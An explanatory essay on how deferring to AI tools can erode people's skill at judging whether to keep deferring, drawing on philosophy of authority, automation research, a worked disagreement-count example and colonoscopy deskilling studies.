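# How relying on AI can weaken the ability to judge whether to rely on it

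## What is deference to AI, and when is it reasonable?

Deference to AI means accepting or acting on an AI system's judgement because it is the system's, without settling the question oneself. People have always deferred to other people, such as doctors and mechanics, and philosophers have worked out in some detail when it is reasonable. AI systems are now candidates for deference too, because some of them outperform the professionals who use them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) gives the example of medical imaging, where AI systems analyse X-rays, MRI and CT scans faster than doctors do and, in some cases, more accurately. The worry is that someone who defers does the task less often, and so may lose the skill she would need to notice that the system has gone wrong.

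In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives a radiologist such a tool. Of every 100 scans that need a yes or a no, she gets 85 right on her own and the tool gets 95 right. For the first few months, she reads each scan and writes down her finding before opening the tool's. The two findings differ on 16 scans in every 100, and biopsies later confirm the tool's finding on 13 of those and hers on 3. She then starts opening the tool's finding first and looking at the scan to see whether she agrees, which she nearly always does. A year later she studies only the scans that puzzle her at a glance, and on a busy afternoon she signs the rest without a closer look. She was not careless at any point, because each change was a fair response to what she had learned about the tool.

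She used machines long before she deferred to one. When software sharpens an image or enlarges a corner of it, she is using a tool, because she still decides for herself whether there is a tumour. In her first months with the AI, she treated its finding as advice and weighed it against her own reading before making up her mind. She began to defer when she let the finding settle the question for her.

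### Raz's test

The best-known account of when one person may reasonably let another decide comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had governments and laws in mind. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Authority, he writes, "removes the decision from one person to another" (quoted in Owens, *What Is the Problem with Authority?*).

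On Raz's service conception of authority, an authority is justified by helping those who follow it do what they already had good reason to do. Under his normal justification thesis, an authority normally has a claim on a person if she would conform better to her own reasons by following it than by trying to work them out for herself. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, uses the stock example of road traffic. Drivers all have reason to avoid collisions, but no driver can decide alone which side of the road everyone will use. A legislator who chooses a side lets them all do what they already wanted to do.

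The test compares how well a person does by following the authority with how well she does by judging alone, so the same authority can pass for one person and fail for another. The tool that gets 95 scans right passes for the radiologist who gets 85 right on her own, but not for a colleague who gets 97.

*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out Raz's further conditions. Getting the matter right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Reading a scan for cancer surely meets this condition, but choosing a career might not. The authority's directives must also rest on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. If its makers tuned an AI scan reader to shorten the hospital's queues, its directives would not rest on the radiologist's reasons. Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, which becomes hard once their skills fade.

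According to Raz's preemption thesis, the judgement of an authority that passes this test should replace the person's own reasons on the matter, and she should not weigh it alongside them. Servile as this sounds, it is supported by a simple argument from the authority's track record, which Lange restates for AI. If a source is reliably better than I am, any compromise between its verdicts and mine will tend to pull the result towards my own level.

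The radiologist's figures show how. On the 84 scans where she and the tool agree, it makes no difference which she follows. On the 16 where they differ, following the tool every time gets 13 right, for a total of 95. If she instead follows her own judgment on half of the 16, chosen at random, she can expect to get 8 of the 16 right, for a total of 90. Overriding the tool helps only if she can pick out the scans on which she is right and it is wrong. If she could find all 3, the total would be 98. The case against blanket preemption depends on that ability, and so does much of what can go wrong later.

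### From action to belief

Raz's account applies less directly to the scan-reading software because nobody has given it a right to be obeyed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall pressed a similar point against Raz, in an exchange that McBride reconstructs. Someone saving for retirement might do best by following a financial expert's directives, so the normal justification thesis seems to give her authority over him. Yet she has no standing to order him about. Raz agreed, but replied that she has epistemic authority, which is authority over what to believe. The saver should believe that the fund she chose is the right one because she, the expert, thinks it is. The radiologist stands in the same position towards her tool as the saver does towards the expert. If the hospital orders its staff to follow the tool's findings, the hospital is exercising practical authority, not the software.

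In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski summarises her own book, which applies both of Raz's theses about authority to belief. The fact that an authority believes something gives a person a reason to believe it that replaces their other reasons. The person is justified in treating it this way if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach a true belief, and avoid a false one, by believing what the authority believes than by working the matter out themselves. She offers a second version in which the aim is a belief that will survive the person's own later reflection. As Kirby reads it, Raz's test concerns a fact that may hold whatever the person believes about it. Zagzebski gives a larger role to the person's own estimate of who is more likely to be right, which can be wrong.

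According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities, since a conscientious person lets them stand in for her own attempt to get the truth. That seems right, and it shows that whether someone is deferring or just using a tool depends little on the kind of device. A doctor can defer to a thermometer about her patient's temperature and still diagnose him herself. The important considerations are which question she has handed over and whether she will need to be able to answer it herself again.

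Some philosophers think that this stretches the word "authority" too far. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, argues that authority works through acts such as ordering or telling. If I copy my neighbour's gardening because he obviously knows what he is doing, he has exercised no authority over me, since he never told me to do anything. Lange, by contrast, holds that an AI system counts as an authority if it is reliable and in a superior position, whether or not it has beliefs or means to communicate them. On either view, the radiologist's reason to defer is the tool's record. Preemption is also still in dispute, as *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) records. Lange rejects it for AI and favours weighing the system's output together with one's own reasons.

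### Relying on what one cannot check

Raz and Zagzebski explain why deferring can be beneficial. John Hardwig had already argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a rational person often has no alternative, which is a stronger claim. He starts by listing things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them but not all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

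Hardwig uses the term "epistemic dependence" for beliefs that a person holds on the strength of others' knowledge when she cannot assess the grounds herself. A layman has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something. The layman has not done the inquiry, and may not be competent to do it or even to understand the expert's evidence. Hardwig holds that the layman's belief is still rational. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more. He points to a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was reached. So "think for yourself" is sometimes bad advice, and a layman who rejects an expert's view because his own objection still seems good to him is making a mistake.

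Hardwig allows that a layman may sometimes refuse to defer, for instance if he finds that the expert is biased or lying. Incompetence is harder to detect. Patients may suspect that their doctor is no good, Hardwig writes, but they would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. They can ask other doctors, but then they are relying on those doctors too. The chain of people relying on people has to end with someone who has the evidence.

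That chain used to end with the radiologist, so her case differs from those Hardwig discusses, in which the layman never had the expert's knowledge and gives up nothing by deferring. She can judge the tool's findings at first and has good reasons to defer to it, but deferring may make her a layman in her own field.

### The skill of doing and the skill of checking

Task skill is how well a person does the task alone. The radiologist, for example, reads 85 scans in 100 correctly. Checking ability is the separate ability to tell good AI judgements from bad ones and notice a change in the AI's reliability. For the radiologist, it would mean finding the 3 scans in 16 on which the tool is wrong and she is right, and noticing when that number has risen to 10.

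Someone can be good at a task without being good at checking it, and vice versa. A diner who cannot cook can tell that the fish is burnt, and a fine radiologist may check badly because she is tired or has stopped expecting errors. How much checking depends on task skill is therefore an open question, and the worry about deference depends on the answer. If people could check AI judgements perfectly well without being able to make such judgements themselves, losing task skill would be regrettable but not a serious problem.

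*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) gives a reason to expect a close connection between skill at a task and the ability to judge whether to rely on AI for it. Most equipment shows signs of failure that users can learn to recognize. For example, radiologists pause an MRI scan when they see that the patient has stopped holding his breath, because they know the image will be poor. AI systems mostly lack such signs. They become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, but users usually can't tell which inputs those are, and a system can give a wrong answer with high confidence. The user is left with a general accuracy figure and her own view of the case, which depends on her skill at the task.

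Buijsman and colleagues also distinguish cognitive deskilling, in which people lose the knowledge and judgement that a task needs, from metacognitive deskilling, in which they lose confidence in their unaided decisions. Metacognitive deskilling is related to losing the ability to check an AI's output, but the two differ because a doctor can lose confidence while her skill is intact, or stay confident after it has declined.

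People may lack a skill because they lost it without practice (deskilling) or because they never learned it, since AI did the work that would have taught them (never-skilling). A radiologist who read scans for fifteen years before an AI tool arrived risks deskilling, while a trainee who has had the tool since her first day risks never-skilling. The trainee may find it harder to notice the gap because she has no earlier standard of her own to compare with.

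Losing a skill is not always a harm. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing that matters, if she and her AI assistant together produce better code than she once did alone. The loss matters most when others rely on the person to catch the AI's errors.

### Bainbridge's operators

Industrial plants put people in that position decades ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes the result in process control, with examples from the flight deck. She observes that engineers automate a process because human operators are slow and make mistakes, but leave the operators to do the tasks the engineers could not automate. The operators have to monitor the system and take over when it fails.

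Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation removes that practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become inexperienced again. Yet he will be called on when something unusual has happened and the job demands more skill than usual. His loss of skill also makes it harder for him to diagnose the system. Bainbridge notes that when the readings look odd, a rusty operator has trouble telling whether the plant is at fault or he misjudged his own last action.

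Knowledge also fades without use, because people recall most easily what they use often. They acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have, a problem now called never-skilling.

Monitoring has two difficulties of its own. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The second difficulty would remain even if the operator never tired. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better than he does, yet they ask him to judge whether its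 decisions are acceptable, without a clear standard to judge them by. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the same point about unskilled monitors, who would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

Her paper is mostly argument. She draws on studies of operators but does not measure how quickly skill fades, and she repeats a worry about later generations without data to support it. Steadying a chemical process by hand also differs from judging an image. But the radiologist has gradually taken on the same two jobs as the plant operator, though nobody planned it.

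Her arrangement can fail in two ways. First, the tool may become worse than she is without her noticing. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those in the tool's training data, and the tool now gets 80 scans right instead of 95. If the radiologist has kept her skill, she would still get 85 right, so by Raz's test she should stop deferring. But the findings on her screen look the same as before, and she keeps signing. If she were better at spotting the tool's errors, she would see that she should stop. Second, her own skill may decline. Suppose that after some years of signing she would get only 70 right alone. The tool, even at 80, is now more accurate than she is. She can compare herself with it accurately and still have no reason to stop deferring, although with her former skill she would have done better than the tool does now.

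## What does a person need in order to tell that an AI's judgement has become worse than their own?

The radiologist can stop deferring at the right time only if she can find out that the tool has become less accurate than she is. Raz's knowability condition addresses the general problem by requiring that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate.

Raz argues that people can't reliably do better by following an authority unless they have reliable beliefs about whom to follow. A patient who picks a surgeon for his firm handshake may end up with an excellent one, but only by luck. Raz requires a reasonable inquiry rather than certainty, and the inquiry should be more thorough where the authority promises a more important improvement. A hospital should therefore check a tool that finds tumours more thoroughly than one that books appointments.

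It is unclear whether the person must believe that the authority is legitimate or only be able to find out. Kirby finds passages in Raz on both sides. Some require a reliable belief, while others give a sound government authority even over extremists who would reject it however long they reflected. Kirby thinks it would be empty to reconcile these passages by saying that the extremists could know "in principle". Suppose that Robert Nozick's libertarian political theory were true, and that his rival John Rawls had studied it in earnest and remained unconvinced. Saying that Rawls could have known this in principle means only that he might have been convinced if he had held other beliefs, which is also true of Kirby's dog.

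The same objection applies to lost skill. If the radiologist could have caught the tool's errors five years ago but can't now, it doesn't help her that someone with her training could in principle catch them. The condition has to concern what she can find out with her current skill and the help she can get. On that reading, an unchanged tool can stop meeting the condition because its user has lost skill.

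### Placani's doubts

Adriana Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, doubts that people can meet the condition, though she does not claim to refute Raz. Her main objection rests on the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. In an example from Michael Bratman, someone may believe that a tall ladder is steady but not accept this until she has checked it, because so much depends on it. Placani argues that Raz's test supports only acceptance. If people would do better by treating someone's directives as binding, they have a reason to act as if that person had authority, but this is not evidence that the person has it.

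This seems to me a more serious problem for governments than for AI tools, because a government claims a right to rule, which is more than a claim to be useful. The radiologist only needs to know whether her tool is more accurate than she is, and its record is evidence of that.

Placani also holds, following the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, that a false belief can explain or excuse what someone does but can't justify it. This does apply to the radiologist who keeps signing after the new scanner arrives and the tool's accuracy drops. She has an excuse, since nobody warned her, but she no longer has the good reason for deferring that she thinks she has.

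Placani's other objections matter more for some uses of AI than for others. A person may be unable to compare the value of being right with the value of deciding for herself, and Raz concedes that it is then undetermined whether she is subject to the authority. This problem rarely comes up with scans, but it might if someone asked a chatbot whether to have a child. Placani also objects that Raz never fully explains the "right reason" that an authority is supposed to bring people closer to, so someone who wants to test an authority may not know what would count as success. A biopsy can show who was right about a scan, but two people who ask whether to forgive a parent may not agree on what a good answer would be.

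Placani also takes up Margaret Martin's argument that Raz's theory makes conflicting demands. To know whether an authority still helps them, people must keep assessing its directives, but under the preemption thesis they must set aside the reasons they would use to assess them. I think Raz has a partial reply. As Placani quotes him, preemption excludes acting on those reasons, so people can still think about them. The radiologist could read every scan, write down her own finding, and then sign the tool's. She stopped reading every scan because it took time and almost never changed the result.

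### Choosing an expert without being one

A person who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson should decide which of two or more rival experts to believe. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* applies Goldman's answer to a novice who hears two climatologists recommend very different interventions. She can't assess the studies they cite or their criticisms of each other. She can notice which of them always has a reply, but people can be good at debating without being good at climatology. This sign is even weaker with a chatbot, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection whether or not its original answer was right.

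She might instead count how many experts take each side. Goldman argued against relying on numbers, and other philosophers have since disputed his argument. Nguyen points out that counting experts assumes she already knows who the real experts are.

Goldman thought an expert's track record was the most promising guide. He argued that a novice can assess that record, even in a field she doesn't understand, because some judgements that she can't evaluate when the expert makes them become easy to check later. A customer may not understand a repairman's diagnosis, but if the machine runs once he has replaced the part, she can see that he was right.

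A track record is harder to use for an AI system than for a person, because it is evidence about the future only while the system and its inputs stay much the same. A mechanic who has done good work for twenty years is unlikely to become a bad one overnight, but a vendor can replace the model behind an AI product that quickly, and a hospital that buys a new scanner changes the images its AI reads. The user therefore needs a record that is kept up to date, in a field where someone can score the AI's judgements.

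### Cognitive islands

Nguyen sorts fields by whether they have an outside test, which is a result that shows a non-expert whether a judgement was good. Anyone can test a self-described expert axe-thrower by handing him an axe and pointing at a target. Other tests apply to a whole profession at once. Nguyen can't assess any single statement by an aeronautical engineer, but planes rarely crash, so he trusts the field and therefore its licences. Some tests require more knowledge than others, and checking up on an accountant, for example, may take some algebra.

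Nguyen calls fields that outsiders can't test "subtle". He says he couldn't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. Outsiders may still be able to judge a subtle field through its links to one they can test, which Philip Kitcher called indirect calibration. Few people can judge particle physics, for example, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

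A cognitive island is a field that has no outside test and no link to a field that has one. On an island, only an expert can recognise an expert. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples, though he doesn't try to prove it and accepts that there may be no perfect islands. He also describes "swamps", where tests exist but are so difficult or obscure that the field behaves like an island for a while. His example, taken from Elijah Millgram, is high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

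Three uses of AI, placed on the scale, show how much the need for task skill varies when people check an AI's work. Weather forecasting is at the easy end, because anyone can see whether it rained. No single day can refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain, but a user who knows no meteorology can keep a diary and see whether it rained on about three in ten such days. Even if every forecaster in the country forgot how to forecast unaided, the public could still notice that the AI's forecasts had become worse. Rare events are an exception, because forecasts of once-in-a-decade floods give people few outcomes to check.

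When an AI reviews a programmer's code, some of the faults it misses show up quickly and others take years. If the program crashes the next day, anyone can see that something went wrong. But a security hole may show no sign until an attacker finds it, and badly organised code may run well and only slow the team down two years later. A manager who can't program can judge the reviews indirectly, by how often the software breaks over a year, but she can't look at a change the AI approved this morning and tell that the AI should have rejected it. A programmer who has kept her skill can do this, but if she lost it, she would find out about a bad reviewer much later, after its mistakes had done more damage.

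Moral advice comes closest to what Nguyen calls a cognitive island, a subject in which people need expertise of their own to recognise an expert. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. Part of her question is factual, such as whether he can manage the stairs, and she may find out later. But no later event will show whether she should have let him take the risk, and feeling relieved afterwards wouldn't show that the advice was good. Nguyen agrees with Sarah McGrath that moral judgement has no independent test, as eyesight does in an eye exam, so people with different values will rank the same advisers differently. If the chatbot's advice gets worse after an update, the woman has little except her own moral judgement with which to notice.

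The radiologist's work is closer to code review. Biopsies provide an outside check, but they come late and only some patients have them. The rest of the time, she depends on her own reading of the scans.

### Runaway echo chambers

In fields where it takes some expertise to recognise an expert, a person with fairly good judgement can still recognise a good adviser and learn from him. Michael Cholbi argued that expert advice is useless in morality, because a novice can't find an expert and an expert doesn't need one. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice, and that even experts are slow to understand some moral questions and overlook others.

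A person can recognise that an adviser has better judgement than she does by assessing his arguments. If she graded him only by how often he agreed with her, every disagreement would count against him. Nguyen gives the example of an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered judgements with new arguments. On reflection, Nguyen usually finds these arguments better than his own, which gives him reason to think that the adviser is the greater expert. The same reasoning would work with an AI system, but only for a user who can still tell a better argument from a worse one.

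A person with bad judgement will tend to pick bad advisers. Those advisers will agree with him and give him reasons, which will make him more confident and his judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It is a risk when someone relies on other experts to check his views, chooses them using his own abilities, and has no way to detect failure that doesn't depend on those same abilities. One of Nguyen's examples is a man who admires pick-up artists and chooses them as his moral guides. They encourage him to lie and manipulate, and each time he consults them he becomes surer that this is fine.

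This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. The man may seek advice often and take it seriously. But on an island, his other abilities won't show him that something is wrong, as they eventually would on the mainland, for example when a bad mechanic's cars don't start.

Listening to everyone equally may be no safer than choosing whom to listen to. Nguyen reports computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which equal listening worked only if more confident people were also more often right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

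Nguyen's argument is about human advisers and rests on reasoning, not data. His claim that runaway echo chambers are inevitable holds at most for true islands and for people whose judgement is already bad. Chatbots might make things worse, since a user who dislikes their moral advice can rephrase the question until he gets advice he likes. Someone with good judgement may also fall into the trap by choosing a good AI adviser and then losing the judgement she used to choose it.

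### Counting disagreements

An invented example can show how much skill a person needs to notice a change. A user and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no questions. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong than on the ones she gets right. She never learns the true answers, so she can only write down her own answer before she sees the AI's and count how often the two differ.

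Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and an AI is right 90% of the time. They disagree when she is right and it is wrong, which is 8% of questions (0.8 × 0.1), and when it is right and she is wrong, which is 18% (0.9 × 0.2). In total, they disagree on 26% of questions. If the AI's accuracy falls to 75%, it has become worse than she is, and they disagree on 35%.

If a user is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, they disagree with probability p(1 − a) + a(1 − p). Each percentage point of accuracy that the AI loses therefore adds 2p − 1 points of disagreement, which is 0.6 for a user who is right 80% of the time and 0.3 for one who is right 65% of the time. It adds none for a user who guesses, because she disagrees with the AI half the time however accurate it is.

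| User's accuracy | Disagreement when the AI is 90% accurate | Disagreement when the AI is 75% accurate | Cases needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 35% | about 160 |
| 65% | 38% | 42.5% | about 730 |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

The figures in the last column are for a user who knows the old rate of disagreement exactly, wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The less skilled user needs between four and five times as many cases because her rate changes only half as much, and a change half the size takes about four times as much data to detect. At ten cases a day, she needs more than two months, while her more skilled colleague needs about sixteen days.

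The less skilled user should still defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time. She may have good reason to complain to the vendor or go back to the previous version, but she will be slow to discover that she does.

Counting disagreements has a worse defect: it can't show whose accuracy has changed. Suppose the AI's accuracy stays at 90% and the user's falls from 80% to 65%. Disagreement rises from 26% to 38%. She would see the same rise if her accuracy had stayed at 80% and the AI's had fallen to 70%. If she assumes her own accuracy hasn't changed, she will conclude that the AI is now worse than she is and go back to deciding alone. She will then get 65% of her cases right, instead of the 90% she would have got by deferring to the AI.

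To read the count correctly, she needs to know her own accuracy, which she can't learn from the count. If her accuracy declines slowly, she may not be alarmed and may come to regard 38% as normal. If the AI's accuracy then falls to 75%, the rate will rise by only another 4.5 points.

Detecting a change is much easier if the true answers arrive later. She can then count the AI's errors directly, and about 40 cases are enough to catch a rise from 10% to 25%, whatever her own skill. On yes-or-no questions, she can look up only the cases where she and the AI disagree, since one of them must be right. From those answers she can tell both that something has changed and whose judgement it was. In every 100 cases at the start, they disagree on 26, and the AI is right on 18 of those and she is right on 8. After the AI gets worse, they disagree on 35, and she is right on 20. If she is the one who has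 got worse, they disagree on 38, and the AI is right on 31 or 32.

Biopsy results can show a radiologist that an AI tool's judgement has become worse, but if they take a month to arrive, the radiologist will go on signing bad findings for at least that long. If the hospital takes biopsies only from patients whom the tool flags, it will learn about false alarms quickly but may not learn about missed tumours until the patients come back ill.

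The example also assumed independent errors, which makes a decline in the AI easier to notice. The radiologist and her tool disagreed on 16 scans in 100, rather than the 18 or 19 expected from independent errors, because some scans were hard for both of them. Copying reduces disagreement much further. Suppose the user in the example looks at the AI's answer first, adopts it without further thought in half of her cases, and judges the rest independently. Disagreement drops to 13%, and rises only to 17.5% when the AI's accuracy falls to 75%. She now needs about 375 cases to notice the decline, although her skill hasn't changed. If she starts copying in the same months that the AI gets worse, disagreement falls from 26% to 17.5%, and she may think the AI has improved.

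Experiments are needed to measure how often real users copy in this way. The radiologist, who opens the tool's finding first and nearly always agrees with it, no longer has a useful count for comparing her judgement with the tool's. She could get one again by writing down her own finding first, as she used to. This would help a trainee less if she learned what a tumour looks like from the tool's findings, because she may have learned its mistakes too.

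## Do people lose skill at a task when AI helps them do it?

A user can judge how well an AI is doing by counting her disagreements with it only if her own accuracy stays steady. To find out whether it does, researchers have to measure how well people do without the AI, because a score achieved with help can hide a large loss of skill. Ideally, they would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for a long time and then test everyone without it. The main studies of experienced professionals fall short of this design, though one experiment with school students comes closer.

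Much of the evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and slowly draws it back, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

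### Experienced doctors with the AI switched off

At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland installed detection software as part of a trial. From then on, whether the software ran depended on the date of the patient's appointment. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months or so before the software arrived with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months or so afterwards. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

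The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards, on days without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. If they were missing more adenomas, the additional ones were probably mainly the less dangerous kind, but advanced adenomas are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest change.

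A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes over the same period. A detection rate depends on how many patients have an adenoma and how often doctors find it. Suppose 40% of the patients in the first period had one. The detection rate of 28.4% would then mean that doctors found an adenoma in 71% of those patients. If 40% of the second group also had one, the rate of 22.4% would mean that the doctors' success had dropped to 56%. But if only about 32% of the second group had one, the rate would have fallen to 22.4% even if the doctors had lost no skill.

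The patients changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways that nobody recorded, and in both periods the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The extra work may also have changed how doctors did the examinations. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so they couldn't tell whether any were hurrying.

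The measured changes explain little of the fall. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to explain a fall of 6 points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 points, but the median age only went from 62 to 59. The second group also included more men, which should have raised the rate because men have more adenomas than women. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. But adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. Comparing the results with similar centres that had no AI over the same months would have helped, because an unrelated cause, such as the end of screening, should have lowered detection there too.

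In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 colonoscopies they did with the AI software running. This was more than they found without it in the same months, but less than they had found before any of them had used it. A randomised trial had earlier shown that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so it would be odd if adopting it had led the centres to find fewer adenomas even when it was on. Detection could have been low both with and without the software because the later patients had fewer adenomas. Loss of skill could also explain both results, because a doctor who has become less thorough may show the camera less of the bowel, and the software can only mark what the camera shows.

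Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, then trials that compare doctors' work with and without AI exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have already lost some skill. That would be an important result if the loss is real.

The fall was also uneven. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most, one of them from 39.7% to about 28%. The authors note that this may be regression to the mean, in which a centre drops back to its normal level after an unusually good few months. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. If the five women had kept their old rate, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2 points instead of 6. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, and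 a result that depends so much on five people could easily be different elsewhere.

If the doctors really did get worse, they may have lost some ability to recognise an adenoma, or they may have stopped looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the second, and suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less while the AI was on. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another possible explanation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal with the same title as the study. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to other parts. A doctor who expects the software to spot polyps might concentrate on unfolding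 the bowel wall so that nothing stays hidden, which would be sensible as long as the software was on and correct.

Replying to the letters, the Polish authors called their study hypothesis-generating and said the field needs trials to establish whether the effect is real. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, which don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

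### After the AI has gone

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors at three clinics worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Each doctor was meant to perform at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, and the trial included 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Six experienced doctors had each done more than 1,000 before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

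The trial measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure is less reliable than the adenoma detection rate, since the doctor judges the size by eye, but it doesn't require waiting for laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved, and only while they had the AI. Pedersen and colleagues had expected it to improve everyone's detection and the improvement to last. The less experienced doctors' rate in the last column, 36.3%, is still above their starting rate, mostly because of a change in who was doing the colonoscopies. Three of the seven, all with fairly low rates from the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the AI was removed, so the doctors with higher rates counted for more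 in the average. A statistical model that allowed for differences between doctors put the odds of finding a polyp only 3% above the starting level, well within chance. The experienced doctors showed no clear change in any phase.

This study is better evidence about lasting loss than the Polish study, but it doesn't rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval is compatible with a true rate of about 23% to 31% after the AI, compared with 28.3% before it. So the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both studies' confidence intervals include a fall of a fifth in the odds of finding something, although the studies measured slightly different things.

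The less experienced doctors had another reason to do well at the end. On average, they did their last set of colonoscopies about 17 months after their first, and people early in their careers usually improve over that much time. If AI reduced their skill while ordinary experience increased it, the two effects might have cancelled out. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time in their data, but acknowledge the problem. Measuring how much improvement to expect would have required a comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout the study.

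The experienced doctors may also have relied on the AI very little. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it. Some endoscopists had found its sound disturbing. If the experienced doctors mostly ignored the AI's boxes, taking the boxes away wouldn't show what happens to people who depend on them.

The timing of the tests differed too. When Budzyń and colleagues measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary and would disappear some time after doctors stopped using AI. That would fit with a loss of attention. A doctor who saw the AI's warning boxes yesterday may half expect them today, but he has little reason to expect them months after the clinic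 removed the software. Still, this idea is only a way to reconcile the two studies, since neither observed a loss among experienced doctors followed by a recovery.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre in Japan from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients who had AI with 2,356 similar patients who didn't. They kept a running total of each group's results, which rises when doctors find more adenomas than expected and falls when they find fewer. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the centre introduced it kept improving, while those who had started below 25% neither improved nor got worse.

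The result is reassuring because three years is long enough for a slow loss of skill to start showing. But the study has the same weakness as the Norwegian trial. Doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, adds that the team included developers of the software and that the study left out beginners. It also mistakenly says that the fall in Poland was largest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 Polish doctors were highly experienced.

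### People who are still learning

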